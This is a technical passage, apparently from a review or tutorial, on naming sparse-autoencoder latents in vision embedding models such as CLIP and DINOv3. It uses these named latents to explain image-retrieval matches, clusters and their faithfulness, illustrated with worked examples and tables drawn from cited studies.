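Suppose t has length 1, b_pre has length 2.3, and b_pre is perpendicular to both t and d. Subtracting b_pre from t leaves the cosine's numerator unchanged but increases its denominator from 1 to √(1 + 2.3²), or about 2.5. A cosine of 0.50 then falls to 0.20 for the same latent and word.

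For a given word, the denominator is the same for every latent, so the order of the latents changes only if d · b_pre varies enough between them. This fits Zaigrajew and colleagues' finding that over 95% of words kept the same best latent.

The 95% figure doesn't guarantee that latents keep their names, because naming a latent involves comparing different words, and ‖t − b_pre‖ varies from word to word. Anyone who switches conventions should count how many names change. They should also choose a new threshold by checking a sample by hand, because a threshold of 0.42 would reject practically everything with b_pre removed.

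### Reading the top images

The most direct way to name a latent is to sort a collection of images by the latent's activation and look at the top ones. This needs no vocabulary and works at any layer. It can also correct a name that came from the decoder direction. For example, Zaigrajew and colleagues list latent 3091 as a valid concept named "alcoholic", with a cosine of 0.52. Five of its six top captions mention beer, and the sixth is about empty alcohol bottles. "Beer" looks like a better name, since "alcoholic" could also suggest a person.

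Naming thousands of latents by eye is tedious, so researchers have used models that read images and write text to do it. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this on synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite images. Most of the experiments used SAEs on embeddings from DINOv3 or, for the slides, from a pathology model. GPT-4.1 was given images in which a latent was active and others in which it wasn't, and wrote a short label for the difference.

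To test a label, they used up to 100 held-out images in which the latent was active and 100 in which it was inactive. GPT-4.1 classified each image as fitting the label or not, and they compared its answers with the activations. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Random guessing gives an F1 of about 50%.

More examples led to better labels. Going from one to 24 raised the average F1 from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue slides and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images.

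For real images, the most strongly activating examples weren't the best ones for naming latents. Meissen and colleagues drew examples at random from above a given percentile of each latent's non-zero activations. The best percentile was the 40th for slides, with an F1 of 69.9%, and the 50th for satellite images, with 71.2%. Using only the most extreme images lowered F1 to 63.6% and 65.0%. Extreme images are often outliers. For example, a latent for weakly stained tissue may be strongest on empty slides, which have little stain but also no tissue. Extreme images also tend to resemble one another, so they don't show everything that activates the latent. For the synthetic faces, which have few such outliers, examples from above the 80th percentile worked well.

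### Correlating activations with word scores

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, combines a word list with evidence from images:

1. Run a large set of images through the model and record the latent's activation for each.
2. Use CLIP to score every image against every candidate word.
3. Assign the word whose scores across the images are most similar to the activations.

If a latent is active on the third, eighth and twentieth photos, and "bicycle" scores high on the same three, the latent gets the name "bicycle". This method only compares the latent's activations with the word's scores on the same images, so it also works for SAEs on patches and for models without a text encoder.

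Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 22 of a CLIP model. They scored each latent's interpretability by the strength of its best match. About 39% of latents scored above the average when the candidates were the 1,197 visual concepts of the Broden dataset. That percentage depends mostly on the shape of the score distribution, so it doesn't measure how many latents have good names.

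They also counted how many entries of each word list turned up among the names:

| Word list | Entries | Found among the names |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (ImageNet concepts) | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER (ImageNet concepts) | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that SAEs capture simple visual concepts but miss many that users may want. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. CLIP-Dissect gives each latent its best-matching word, and the count doesn't appear to require a minimum match quality. With 55 latents for every Broden concept, most concepts could be assigned at least once even if many matches were poor. Conversely, many common English words don't describe anything visible, so we shouldn't expect any image SAE to have latents for them.

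Correlation also can't separate concepts that occur together. If every train in the collection is on a track, "train" and "railway" will have similar scores, and a latent for one can easily get the name of the other. CLIP's own mistakes are harder to detect. If CLIP gives photos of huskies a high score for "snow" even when they contain no snow, a husky latent may get the name "snow" and appear to match it well.

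### Near misses and generated counterfactuals

One way to separate a concept from whatever accompanies it is to compare active images with similar images that lack the concept. Meissen and colleagues tried this with real and with generated images. They start from the embedding z of an active image and move it along the latent's direction v until it reaches a lower target a*:

z* = z + (a* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖²

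Here a(z) is the current level along v. Dividing by ‖v‖² makes the new level exactly a*, whatever the length of v. For a near miss, they search for the real image whose embedding is closest to z*. For a generated counterfactual, they use a diffusion model that turns embeddings back into pictures, producing one at a high level and one at a low level, ideally the same face with and without glasses.

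The table gives the average F1 of GPT-4.1's labels with each kind of negative example.

| Negative examples | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Near misses, by embedding | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Near misses made the labels worse than using no negatives. Meissen and colleagues think this happened because real images that differ in only one concept are rare, so the near misses also differed in many irrelevant ways. A simpler cause may be that their search formula doesn't exclude images in which the latent is active, so some of the negatives may have contained the concept. Near misses from search results might work better if someone first checked that the latent is inactive in them.

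Random negatives are a better default than counterfactuals, which helped only with faces. Face concepts are often things like hats that can be added or removed, but it is much less clear what a satellite photo of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, counterfactuals did not help with every labelling model. With Qwen3-VL, an open-weights model, they reached 64.7%, compared with 66.9% for random negatives. Counterfactuals also required a diffusion model, which took about three and a half days to train on four A100 graphics cards.

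The method transfers to CLIP-style models, at least on faces. Labels from counterfactuals reached 67.3% for CLIP and 69.2% for SigLIP, close to the result for DINOv3. But these are averages over latents of very different quality. For 281 of the 512 face latents, neither random negatives nor counterfactuals gave a label with an F1 above 75%.

### How names go wrong

A name can be too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues show a latent whose nearest word is "6", with a cosine of 0.40, so the name narrowly fails the cosine check. The latent's top captions mention the "fifth day", a 60th anniversary, a 75th anniversary and the number 63, so "numbers" would be a better name. If two photos both activate this latent, the explanation that they share a 6 will often be false.

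Another latent has cosines of 0.45 with "hl", 0.44 with "hri" and 0.43 with "hig". Its top captions include "hard rock artist, the heavy band" and others about a hawk, a habitat and a harbour, so it seems to track words that start with h. All three cosines pass the 0.42 threshold, but the latent fails the ratio check because 0.45/0.44 is far below 2. This latent is number 17006, so it must come from a larger dictionary than the one with 6,144 latents.

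A general word can also be close to several specific latents. For example, "mammal" may match both a cat latent and a dog latent. Conversely, a latent's best-matching words are sometimes all dog breeds when the right name is "dog". Zaigrajew and colleagues checked each latent's best-matching words by hand to find such cases. They are much easier to notice in a list of the top five or ten words than from a single name.

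If the right word is missing from the vocabulary, the method assigns a related one. *Discover-then-Name* describes two latents that were both named "bridge", although one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave better names. Removing "bridge" instead changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a famous bridge of the corresponding type. Without "tree", a latent that responds to Christmas trees was named "ornaments" and another was named "branches". A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would reasonably assume that CLIP had recognised the city.

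A name that fits the images that activate a latent most strongly can also be wrong for the pair being explained. In the search experiment of Zaigrajew and colleagues, the photo of an Irish police car has an activation of 0.3 for the latent "germany". They had to raise the activation to 20 or more before a German police car appeared in the results. At 0.3, the latent might reflect something that many European police cars share, or it might only help the reconstruction. It would be wrong to list "germany" as something that two Irish police cars have in common, even if the name fits at 20.

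### Whether a latent deserves a single name

Some latents respond to several unrelated things, so any single name would mislead. Pach and colleagues test for this with their activation-weighted average of image similarities, which they call the monosemanticity score (MS):

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ, over all pairs of different images n and m

Here ãₙ is the latent's activation for image n, rescaled from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of images n and m. DINOv2 is a separate model, so CLIP isn't used to evaluate its own latents.

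Suppose three photos have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The first two have a similarity of 0.7, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so the score is 0.596/1.16, or 0.51. If the third photo's activation were 0.9, the score would fall to 0.30, because the dissimilar photo would count about as much as the other two.

The score uses every image, so nobody has to decide how many top images to include. But many weak activations can outweigh a few strong ones. If a latent has a rescaled activation of 1 in 50 images and 0.05 in another 8,500, pairs of strong images make up only about 1% of the total weight. The score would be low even if all 50 strong images were koalas. This matters less for the SAEs of Pach and colleagues, which keep about 20 latents active per image, than for an SAE that keeps a thousand active. For dense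 SAEs, it is worth also computing the score using only activations above a cut-off.

Weighting also affects the comparison with CLIP's original coordinates, whose best score is 0.01, compared with 0.82 for the best latent of an SAE of the same width. The original coordinates can be negative, so rescaling puts ordinary images in the middle of the range. Almost every pair of images then contributes to the score, which ends up close to the average similarity of random images, so a coordinate could score low even if its top images were very consistent.

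To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from a pool of 71 people on Mechanical Turk. For each question, people saw the images of two latents and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time, assuming that score differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 100% for the largest differences but only 56.6% for differences below 0.1, which is little better than chance, so two latents with scores of 0.55 and 0.60 are effectively tied.

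A low score is a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that a latent has no single meaning. The images for "asleep" show many species, and those for "trio" can show any three people, so their DINOv2 embeddings may be dissimilar even though one word describes each set. A high score can also mislead, because a latent that is active in only two nearly identical photos would score close to 1. Nor does the score provide a name, since a latent whose images all show koalas might still be responding to grey fur.

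Choosing an SAE for its high scores can leave more of the embedding unexplained. Stricter sparsity generally made latents more monosemantic, but with about 20 active latents the SAE explained only 66.8% of the variance. About a third of the variance would remain in the residual, and good names for the latents wouldn't make up for that.

### A protocol for names

A name makes a prediction, namely that the latent is active in images that fit the name and inactive in the others. Meissen and colleagues test this on unseen images with two measures:

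- Precision is the share of images fitting the name in which the latent is active.
- Recall is the share of images with the latent active that fit the name.

Recall matters more than precision when explaining a match, because the reader sees the name whenever the latent is active. Both measures also help identify naming errors. Calling the numbers latent "6" would give low recall, since most of its images contain other numbers. Calling a dog latent "mammal" would give high recall but low precision, since most mammals don't activate it.

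The following protocol combines the methods above:

1. Set aside test images that play no part in the naming, and keep the pair to be explained out of both sets.
2. Look at a sample of the latent's images, or compute its monosemanticity score, and stop if they have nothing in common.
3. Collect candidate names from the nearest words and from a vision-language model. Give the model about 24 active images from a wide range of activations and as many random inactive ones.
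4. Divide the latent's non-zero activations on the test images into four equal groups, and draw 25 images from each. Add 100 images in which it is inactive.
5. Have a person, or a different model from the one that proposed the name, decide whether the name fits each image without seeing the activations.
6. Report precision and recall, along with the result for each group.

Suppose the name "police car" gives these illustrative results:

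| Activation | Images that fit the name |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 24 of 25 |
| Second quarter | 22 of 25 |
| Third quarter | 15 of 25 |
| Lowest quarter | 4 of 25 |
| Inactive | 3 of 100 |

Recall is 65% and precision is 65/68, or 96%, so F1 is 77%. The name is wrong for most images in the lowest quarter, even though the F1 looks acceptable. A sensible rule would be to use "police car" only when both photos are in the upper half of the range, where the name fits 92% of the time, and otherwise to show the latent without a name.

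The 96% precision was also measured on a test set in which half the images activate the latent. If only 2% of the whole collection does, the 3% of inactive images that fit the name outnumber the active images that fit it. Precision then drops to 31%, meaning that more than two thirds of the police cars don't activate the latent. The name can still be used to describe a match, but the latent would be a poor way to find all the police cars.

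A wrong name can still score well if it is correlated with the right one. Meissen and colleagues show that if a latent detects its true concept with an F1 of φ, and the proposed name overlaps with that concept to a degree c, the measured F1 is about c × φ. A measured F1 of 81% could mean that the name is exactly right and φ is 81%, or that the name is wrong and both c and φ are 90%. In a test with known facial attributes, their pipeline labeled red lipstick "Dark/Black Lipstick" and dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", yet its labels averaged 85.2%, only three points below the true labels.

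The remedy is to include test images that fit one rival name but not another. For the lipstick latent, these would be faces with red lipstick and faces with black lipstick. For "police car", they would be ambulances with similar markings and unmarked cars from the same angle.

If no candidate name passes, the latent should stay unnamed. The explanation can still list its contribution, for example as "latent 812 (no reliable name): 0.04", and show a few images from the same activation range as the pair. Omitting the latent would make the named latents seem to account for more of the match than they do. Guessing a name would be worse, because readers couldn't tell the guess from a name that passed.

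## Explaining retrieved lists and clusters

An image search returns a list of results, and photo software may sort a collection into clusters. Explaining either requires combining explanations of many image pairs, which is harder than explaining a single pair because two results can match the same query for different reasons.

### The police-car search

Zaigrajew and colleagues list the eight strongest latents for each photo in their police-car search, where a photo of an Irish police car retrieved another Irish car and then a British one. The lists identify which concepts recur but not how much each adds to the score, so they don't show why the Irish car ranks above the British one.

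Zaigrajew and colleagues also run the search on the SAE activations, using Manhattan distance:

D(A, B) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

where the a's and b's are the activations of the two images. Every latent has its own term and there are no cross terms, so the distance is easy to divide among the latents. But the terms measure how the images differ, and a latent with the same activation in both adds nothing. Since |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b), the distance can also be written as

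D(A, B) = Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢ − 2 Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

The last sum measures what the images share. The first sum is the same for every result, but the second is smaller for images with a low total activation, which moves them up the ranking. Suppose the query's activations add up to 50. A result with a total of 40 and an overlap of 30 is at a distance of 50 + 40 − 2 × 30 = 30. A result with a total of 60 and an overlap of 36 is at a distance of 50 + 60 − 2 × 36 = 38, so it ranks lower although it has more in common with the query.

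Manhattan distance also gives more weight to small differences than squared Euclidean distance does. If 1,000 latents each differ by 0.05, they add 50 to the Manhattan distance, while a latent that goes from 0 to 20 adds only 20. In squared Euclidean distance, the same differences add 2.5 and 400. This matters for an SAE with about a thousand active latents per image, many of which may only help the reconstruction. Setting very small activations to zero before the search would reduce the problem.

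The police cars are a single illustrated example, so they don't show whether searching on activations finds better matches in general. A user who switches to Manhattan distance also needs a new explanation, because the contributions to CLIP's cosine no longer explain the ranking.

### Measured results for search by concept

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, measured a related kind of search, in which the user chooses the part of the query that matters. Their dictionary has a group of directions for each concept, such as "animal". During training, image labels determine which groups may be active. The approximation of an embedding is then

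x ≈ v₁ + v₂ + … + v_S

where vⱼ is a non-negative combination of the directions for concept j. To search for the animal in a photo, the method takes only the animal part v of the query and ranks every other image y by cos(v, y).

The table shows mean average precision over the top 20 results for CLIP ViT-L/14 on two photo collections. The score is highest when all 20 results are relevant. For a photo of a dog, any animal is relevant in the broad test, but only dogs are relevant in the fine test. Training used only the broad labels.

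| Search | MSCOCO, broad | MSCOCO, fine | Pascal VOC, broad | Pascal VOC, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.794 | 0.694 | 0.851 | 0.784 |
| SpLiCE, whole reconstruction | 0.747 | 0.659 | 0.794 | 0.783 |
| SpLiCE, chosen concept only | 0.681 | 0.564 | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| SLiCC autoencoder, labels guessed by CLIP | 0.891 | 0.689 | 0.927 | 0.810 |
| SLiCC autoencoder, true labels | 0.975 | 0.810 | 0.987 | 0.885 |

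Ordinary CLIP is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it isn't told which concept the user wants. This can matter a lot when the concept is a small part of the picture. In one example with DINOv2 embeddings, the query image had a bicycle in the background, and neither of the top two ordinary results contained one. Filtering by the bicycle concept retrieved relevant images.

The filtered version of SpLiCE had the same information about the target but still did worse than ordinary CLIP on MSCOCO. Li and colleagues assigned each SpLiCE word to the concept with the closest text embedding and kept only the words for the chosen concept. This filtering discards much of what makes one animal photo resemble another. A decomposition can therefore describe an image adequately and still be a poor basis for search.

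The gains from SLiCC may not carry over to an ordinary SAE, whose training doesn't use labels. Li and colleagues also built a version that learns its groups without labels, but they show only example images for it.

### From pairs to groups

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues extend their pairwise explanations to a group by averaging. They compute each latent's importance by ablation for every pair of images in the group:

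group importance of latent i = average of Δᵢ(x, y) over all pairs

A group of 250 images has 31,125 pairs. With cosine ablation, each pair needs its own calculation. The fixed-length shares are much cheaper because their average has a closed form. For n embeddings of length 1,

group share of latent i = [n² āᵢ(dᵢ · x̄) − Σ aᵢ(dᵢ · x)] / (n(n − 1))

Here āᵢ is the latent's average activation in the group, x̄ is the average embedding, and the sum runs over the n images. The second term removes each image's comparison with itself. For a large group, the result is close to āᵢ(dᵢ · x̄), so one pass through the images is enough to compute it. The shares of all latents, together with the mean and residual, add up to the group's average cosine.

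As with a single pair, it helps to subtract a baseline from each latent's share. For a cluster, the baseline is the same latent's share for the whole collection, and the difference shows what sets the cluster apart.

Averaging contributions can hide differences within a list. Suppose ten shirts match a query. Stripes contribute 0.20 to five of the matches and the neckline contributes 0.20 to the other five. The average is 0.10 for each, which doesn't describe any of the ten matches. Reporting how many results each latent contributes to helps, as does splitting the list if the reasons differ.

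Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, build a method around this problem. They observe that each neighbour of a query tends to share a concept with it, but that the neighbours need not share that concept with one another. Their method doesn't use an SAE:

1. Collect a large neighbourhood of the query by cosine similarity.
2. For each neighbour, compare it with all the others and fit two bell curves to the scores.
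3. Choose the neighbour whose two curves are furthest apart, provided that both contain enough images and the query belongs to the higher one.
4. Treat the images in the higher curve as sharing a concept, and find the main directions in which they vary.
5. Project the query onto those directions and search for its nearest images.
6. Remove those directions from the images closest to the group's average, then repeat from step 2.

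Step 3 measures separation as (μ₁ − σ₁) − (μ₂ + σ₂), where μ and σ are each curve's mean and standard deviation, and curve 1 is the higher one. If the curves are at 0.70 ± 0.05 and 0.45 ± 0.08, the separation is 0.65 − 0.53 = 0.12.

For a picture of an astronaut, the resulting groups included astronauts with a planet behind them, people exploring with backpacks, sunsets and cartoon astronauts. Nizan and colleagues had to interpret each group by looking at its images. An SAE could show which latents distinguish each group from the others. If the top latents for the sunset group were unrelated to sunsets, that would be a reason to distrust the dictionary or the names given to its latents.

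### The clothing example

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues instead group results by their explanations. They fix a query and calculate an explanation vector for every other image, with one entry for each latent's importance to the match. They then use UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, to place images with similar explanations close together. Two shirts that look rather different can therefore be neighbours on the map if they match the query for the same reasons.

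They tried this with their DINOv3 clothing SAE of 1,500 latents, using a striped long-sleeved shirt as the query. The stripe latent (c1184), the neckline and the background contrast were among the main reasons a group of striped T-shirts matched it.

In a group of dissimilar images, the latents that lowered the similarity most were latent 467, which responds to striped long-sleeved shirts, and latent 1316, which responds to T-shirts with a print in the middle. A random sample showed only printed T-shirts. Explaining the group by these latents is more useful than listing what the shirts have in common, since nearly all of the photos show an upper-body garment.

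In another experiment, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues drew a map of the embeddings of the 250 images with the highest activations for c1184. They picked out several groups and averaged the explanations in each. Printed T-shirts and garments with straps formed separate groups, and short-sleeved striped shirts were on the opposite side of the map from long-sleeved ones. A designer could use such a map to find subcategories that are unlabelled in the catalogue.

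UMAP preserves near neighbours better than large distances, so the gap between the sleeve groups needs checking against the original similarities. The groups also need to be tested on new photos, because the SAE was trained on data from the test images used in the case study.

DINOv3 has no text encoder, so Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues interpreted the latents by looking at image crops. Their method works on any embedding, but the groups may differ in CLIP, which learned from captions.

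### Finding matches with the same explanation

Explanation vectors also let a user search for image pairs that match for the same reason as a given pair, which Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues call exemplar retrieval. The user supplies two matching images without saying why they match, and the system ranks each candidate pair by the dot product of its explanation vector with that of the original pair.

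In one of the paper's four examples, given a pair of striped shirts, the method found others with stripes, while the baseline found plain ones. In the other three, the method preserved a dark colour, a neckline and a sleeve style.

The evidence is qualitative, with no success rate over a larger set of pairs. The baseline is also weak because it looks for pairs with nearly the same cosine similarity as the original. Two pairs can both score 0.70 for unrelated reasons, so this baseline had little chance of finding the right concept. Searching with the average of the two embeddings would be a harder test.

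Ranking by dot product has a further drawback, as these illustrative numbers show.

| Pair | Stripes | Neckline | Background contrast | Dot product with original | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | | |
| Candidate 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.032 | 1.00 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.037 | 0.41 |

Candidate 1 matches for almost exactly the same reasons as the original. But the dot product ranks candidate 2 first, because its stripes contribute slightly more and the dot product doesn't penalise its large background contribution. The cosine between explanation vectors correctly ranks candidate 1 first. It can still rank very weak matches highly, so the search should also require a minimum similarity between the two images.

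Another difficulty is the number of candidate pairs, which is about 50 million for a collection of 10,000 photos. Keeping one of the original images and searching only for a new partner reduces this to about 10,000.

### Locating a latent in the image

A group of images may share a latent without it being obvious which part of each image activates it. An SAE on patch embeddings directly gives a map of where the latent is active. With an SAE on the final embedding, one can cover one patch at a time, embed the image again and record how much the latent's activation drops. Overlaying these drops on the image shows which areas the activation depends on.

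Such a map can mislead if the latent depends on the whole picture. Vision transformers often have a few outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large vectors. They tend to appear in plain areas such as the background, and they carry information about the whole image but lose much of the detail of their own patch. A latent that is active on one of these tokens may put a bright spot on empty sky, even though what it represents has little to do with the sky.

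Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, developed a test for this, which they call the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). They trained SAEs on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP models and scored each latent as follows:

1. Find the five images that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut out two overlapping crops, one shifted by a single patch to the right and down.
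3. Map the latent's activation in each crop, keeping only the patches that both crops contain.
4. Measure how far the activation has to move to turn one map into the other.
5. Divide by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images.

The shared patches have identical pixels in both crops and differ only in their position in the crop and some of their surroundings, so a latent that responds to local detail should activate on the same patches in both. In ViT-B/16, the crops share 13 × 13 patches, a region with a diagonal of 18.4 patch widths. If all of a latent's activation moves three patches sideways, its CDS is 3/18.4, or 0.16.

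Ro and colleagues set a threshold for each model by looking at the distribution of scores. They call latents that score above it global and the others local.

| CLIP model | Threshold | Local latents | Global latents | Share global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.13 | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

In ViT-B/16, the total activation of the global latents averaged 83 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other tokens. The maps of local latents usually covered a particular object or visual detail, while those of global latents were diffuse. The images that activated a global latent often had less in common, although some sets showed a consistent theme.

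For ViT-B/16, only removing the local latents lowered performance. A simple classifier trained on the patch embeddings reached 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 64.9% without the local latents and 75.5% without the global ones. On a task that labels every pixel, the score fell from 25.9 to 11.7 without the local latents and was 26.0 without the global ones. Local latents therefore seem to carry most of the detail about where things are.

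But global latents still carry useful information. When Ro and colleagues removed the local latents in the 336-pixel model, classification improved from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the rest of the embedding contained plenty of information about the class. It would therefore be a mistake to delete global latents from an explanation just because they make poor heat maps.

A low CDS means that a latent's map is stable, but the map can still be large. A latent for sky, for example, could cover half the picture. A high CDS can come from global information, but it can also have other causes, such as a weak latent that switches on and off between crops. These results are for SAEs on patches, so the proportions of local and global latents may differ for the final embedding.

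The shifted crops are still a useful check on any heat map. If the bright area stays on the police car's markings in both crops, the map is reasonable evidence about location. If it moves to another part of the photo, the explanation should omit the map and describe the latent as depending on the whole image.

### Changing the similarity to suit a user

An explanation may show that a search is matching on something the user doesn't care about. CSIM, the cosine between two lists of activations, lets users correct this by changing the weight of each latent. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues call this Human Similarity Steering. Despite the name, they didn't fit the measure to human judgments or collect any. They chose the weights themselves and left a user study to future work.

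The sleeve test described earlier was one of five. For all five, the researchers used an SAE with 100 latents, trained on DINOv3 embeddings of the VITON-HD clothing photos, and selected 59 latents they considered relevant. They then tested the latents on a different clothing collection, Dress Code. For each concept, they took up to 200 images with the highest activations and compared each with 20 random partners. This table shows the average similarity for pairs that differ in one property.

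| Images compared | All 100 latents | 59 chosen latents | Without the latents for the property | Only the latents for the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and solid colours | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| V-neck and crew neck | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Florals and stripes | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Slim and pleated | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

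Every change goes in the intended direction, though the increase for necklines is very small. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues think patterns and other features dominate the similarity of those garments. The results show that the selected latents track the properties and carry over to another clothing collection. Ignoring a difference between two images usually raises their similarity score, so the results don't show that the new scores agree with what shoppers consider similar.

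One could test this directly by having people rate the similarity of several hundred pairs, fitting the 59 weights to some of the ratings and predicting the rest. The fitted weights would then be evidence about how people judge similarity, and large departures from equal weights would show where the original model's similarities differ from people's judgments.

Steering also can't recover a property that the latents barely represent. In a separate test with 1,000 latents, turning a photo grey left its CSIM with the original at 0.997 and inverting its colours left it at 0.956, whereas adding Gaussian noise reduced it to 0.051. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues attribute the high scores to DINOv3's embeddings. A user who cares about colour would therefore need a different model.

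### A template for one result

A report on a retrieved image should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. The following example uses illustrative numbers for a police-car search:

- **Pair:** query photo 0412 and the first result, photo 7730.
- **Model and dictionary:** CLIP ViT-L/14, with a Matryoshka SAE of 6,144 latents.
- **Score:** centred cosine of 0.62.
- **Baseline:** an average of 0.47 for results 11 to 50, which gives photo 7730 a lead of 0.15.
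- **Rule:** fixed-length shares for the score, and differences from the baseline for the lead.

The contributions follow in a table:

| Part | Name check | Share of score | Share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Police car" | Fits 46 of 50 test images | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| "Chequered pattern" | Fits 41 of 50 test images | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Latent 812 | No reliable name | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Other latents, positive | Not listed | +0.58 | +0.11 |
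| Other latents, negative | Not listed | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Residual and SAE offset | No latent | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Total | | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The name checks follow the protocol described earlier. Heat maps that pass the shifted-crop check can accompany the named latents.

The unexplained share depends on whether we want to explain the photo's score or its lead over the others. The two named latents supply 0.10 of the 0.62 score, so 84% of the score has no named explanation. They supply 0.08 of the 0.15 lead, which leaves 47% of the lead unexplained. The report should give both percentages, because "police car" and "chequered pattern" explain about half of why this photo beat the others but only a small part of why it resembles the query. The SAE's residual makes up only 5% of the score here, so most of the unexplained score comes from latents that the SAE found but the table doesn't name.

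An explanation of a cluster gives the number of images instead of the pair, and the average cosine within the cluster instead of the pair's score. The baseline can be the average cosine in the whole collection. The explanation should also give the percentage of pairs to which each latent contributes noticeably, so readers can tell a property of the whole cluster from one that is strong in only a few images.

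## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Someone who explains a match by the latents "police car" and "chequered pattern" claims that these latents account for a certain part of the similarity score, that the ranking would change without them, and that their names are right. The tests on unseen images described earlier check the names. The first two claims concern faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what determines the score, rather than how plausible it looks.

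The claim about amounts is easy to check because the fixed-length shares, the mean and the residual must add up to the score. If they don't, there is a mistake in the code. Testing the claim about the ranking requires an intervention, such as removing a latent and searching again. With an SAE on the final embedding, removal only means subtracting a vector and recomputing a dot product, without running CLIP again. This can show that a latent matters to the score, but showing that it tracks something in the picture requires changing the picture.

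The benchmark in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) also gives separate scores for how well the decoder directions describe the embedding space and how well the activations work as a representation of their own. When the researchers aligned the SAEs of different models, a good score on one did not reliably come with a good score on the other.

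### Collages with known contents

Roberts and colleagues tested removal on images whose contents they controlled. Each image is a 2 × 2 collage of photos from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as trucks, frogs and ships. They used one picture per class, so two collages with a truck contain the same truck. For each of six vision models, they trained SAEs with ten latents on 2,000 collages. Only SigLIP was trained on images with text. The other models were DINOv2, DINOv3, ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a plain vision transformer.

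Each class was matched with the latent whose activation best predicts whether that class appears in a collage. For the TopK SAEs, these predictions were right at least 98% of the time with five of the models and 90% of the time with SigLIP. Since each collage contains four of the ten classes, always guessing "absent" would be right 60% of the time.

The next test swaps concepts between two collages. Suppose x has a truck where y has a frog, and the other three pictures are the same. Roberts and colleagues subtract the truck latent's contribution from x's embedding, add the frog latent's contribution from y's, and do the reverse to y's embedding. If the latents capture the two pictures, the embeddings trade places and their similarity stays the same. The median deviation in cosine was within 10% for all SAE types, even when three of the four pictures differed, which the researchers describe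 as about 90% recovery.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a swap that changes nothing would recover the score perfectly. Suppose the swap transfers a fraction p of the true difference between the embeddings:

x′ = x + p(y − x)

y′ = y − p(y − x)

Suppose each embedding moves a fraction p of the way toward the other's original position. The cosine is unchanged at p = 0, where the embeddings stay where they are, and at p = 1, where they swap positions. For values in between, they end up closer together, and at p = ½ they coincide. For two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.80, p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both give a new cosine of 0.87, a deviation of 8%. A deviation below 10% is therefore consistent with latents that carry nearly all of an image's effect on the embedding and with latents that carry very little of it.

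Editing only x would separate the two cases, because the cosine between x′ and the unedited y would be 0.84 for p = 0.1 and almost 1 for p = 0.9. In practice it would not reach 1, because the latents don't encode a picture's position in the collage.

Roberts and colleagues also removed shared concepts from one image in each of 3,000 pairs. When the collages had all four pictures in common, the cosine fell by 6.7% on average and decreased in 95% of pairs. When they had only one picture in common, it fell by 21% on average and decreased in 91% of pairs.

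This test also lacks a control. On average, subtracting a vector with a random direction and length a from an embedding of length 1 leaves its dot product with the other embedding unchanged but increases its length to √(1 + a²), which divides the cosine by that factor. A random vector of length 0.39 would produce the same 6.7% drop. The increase from 6.7% to 21% is more convincing, because a random vector would on average cause the same percentage drop at every level of similarity.

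### How far an edit moves the embedding

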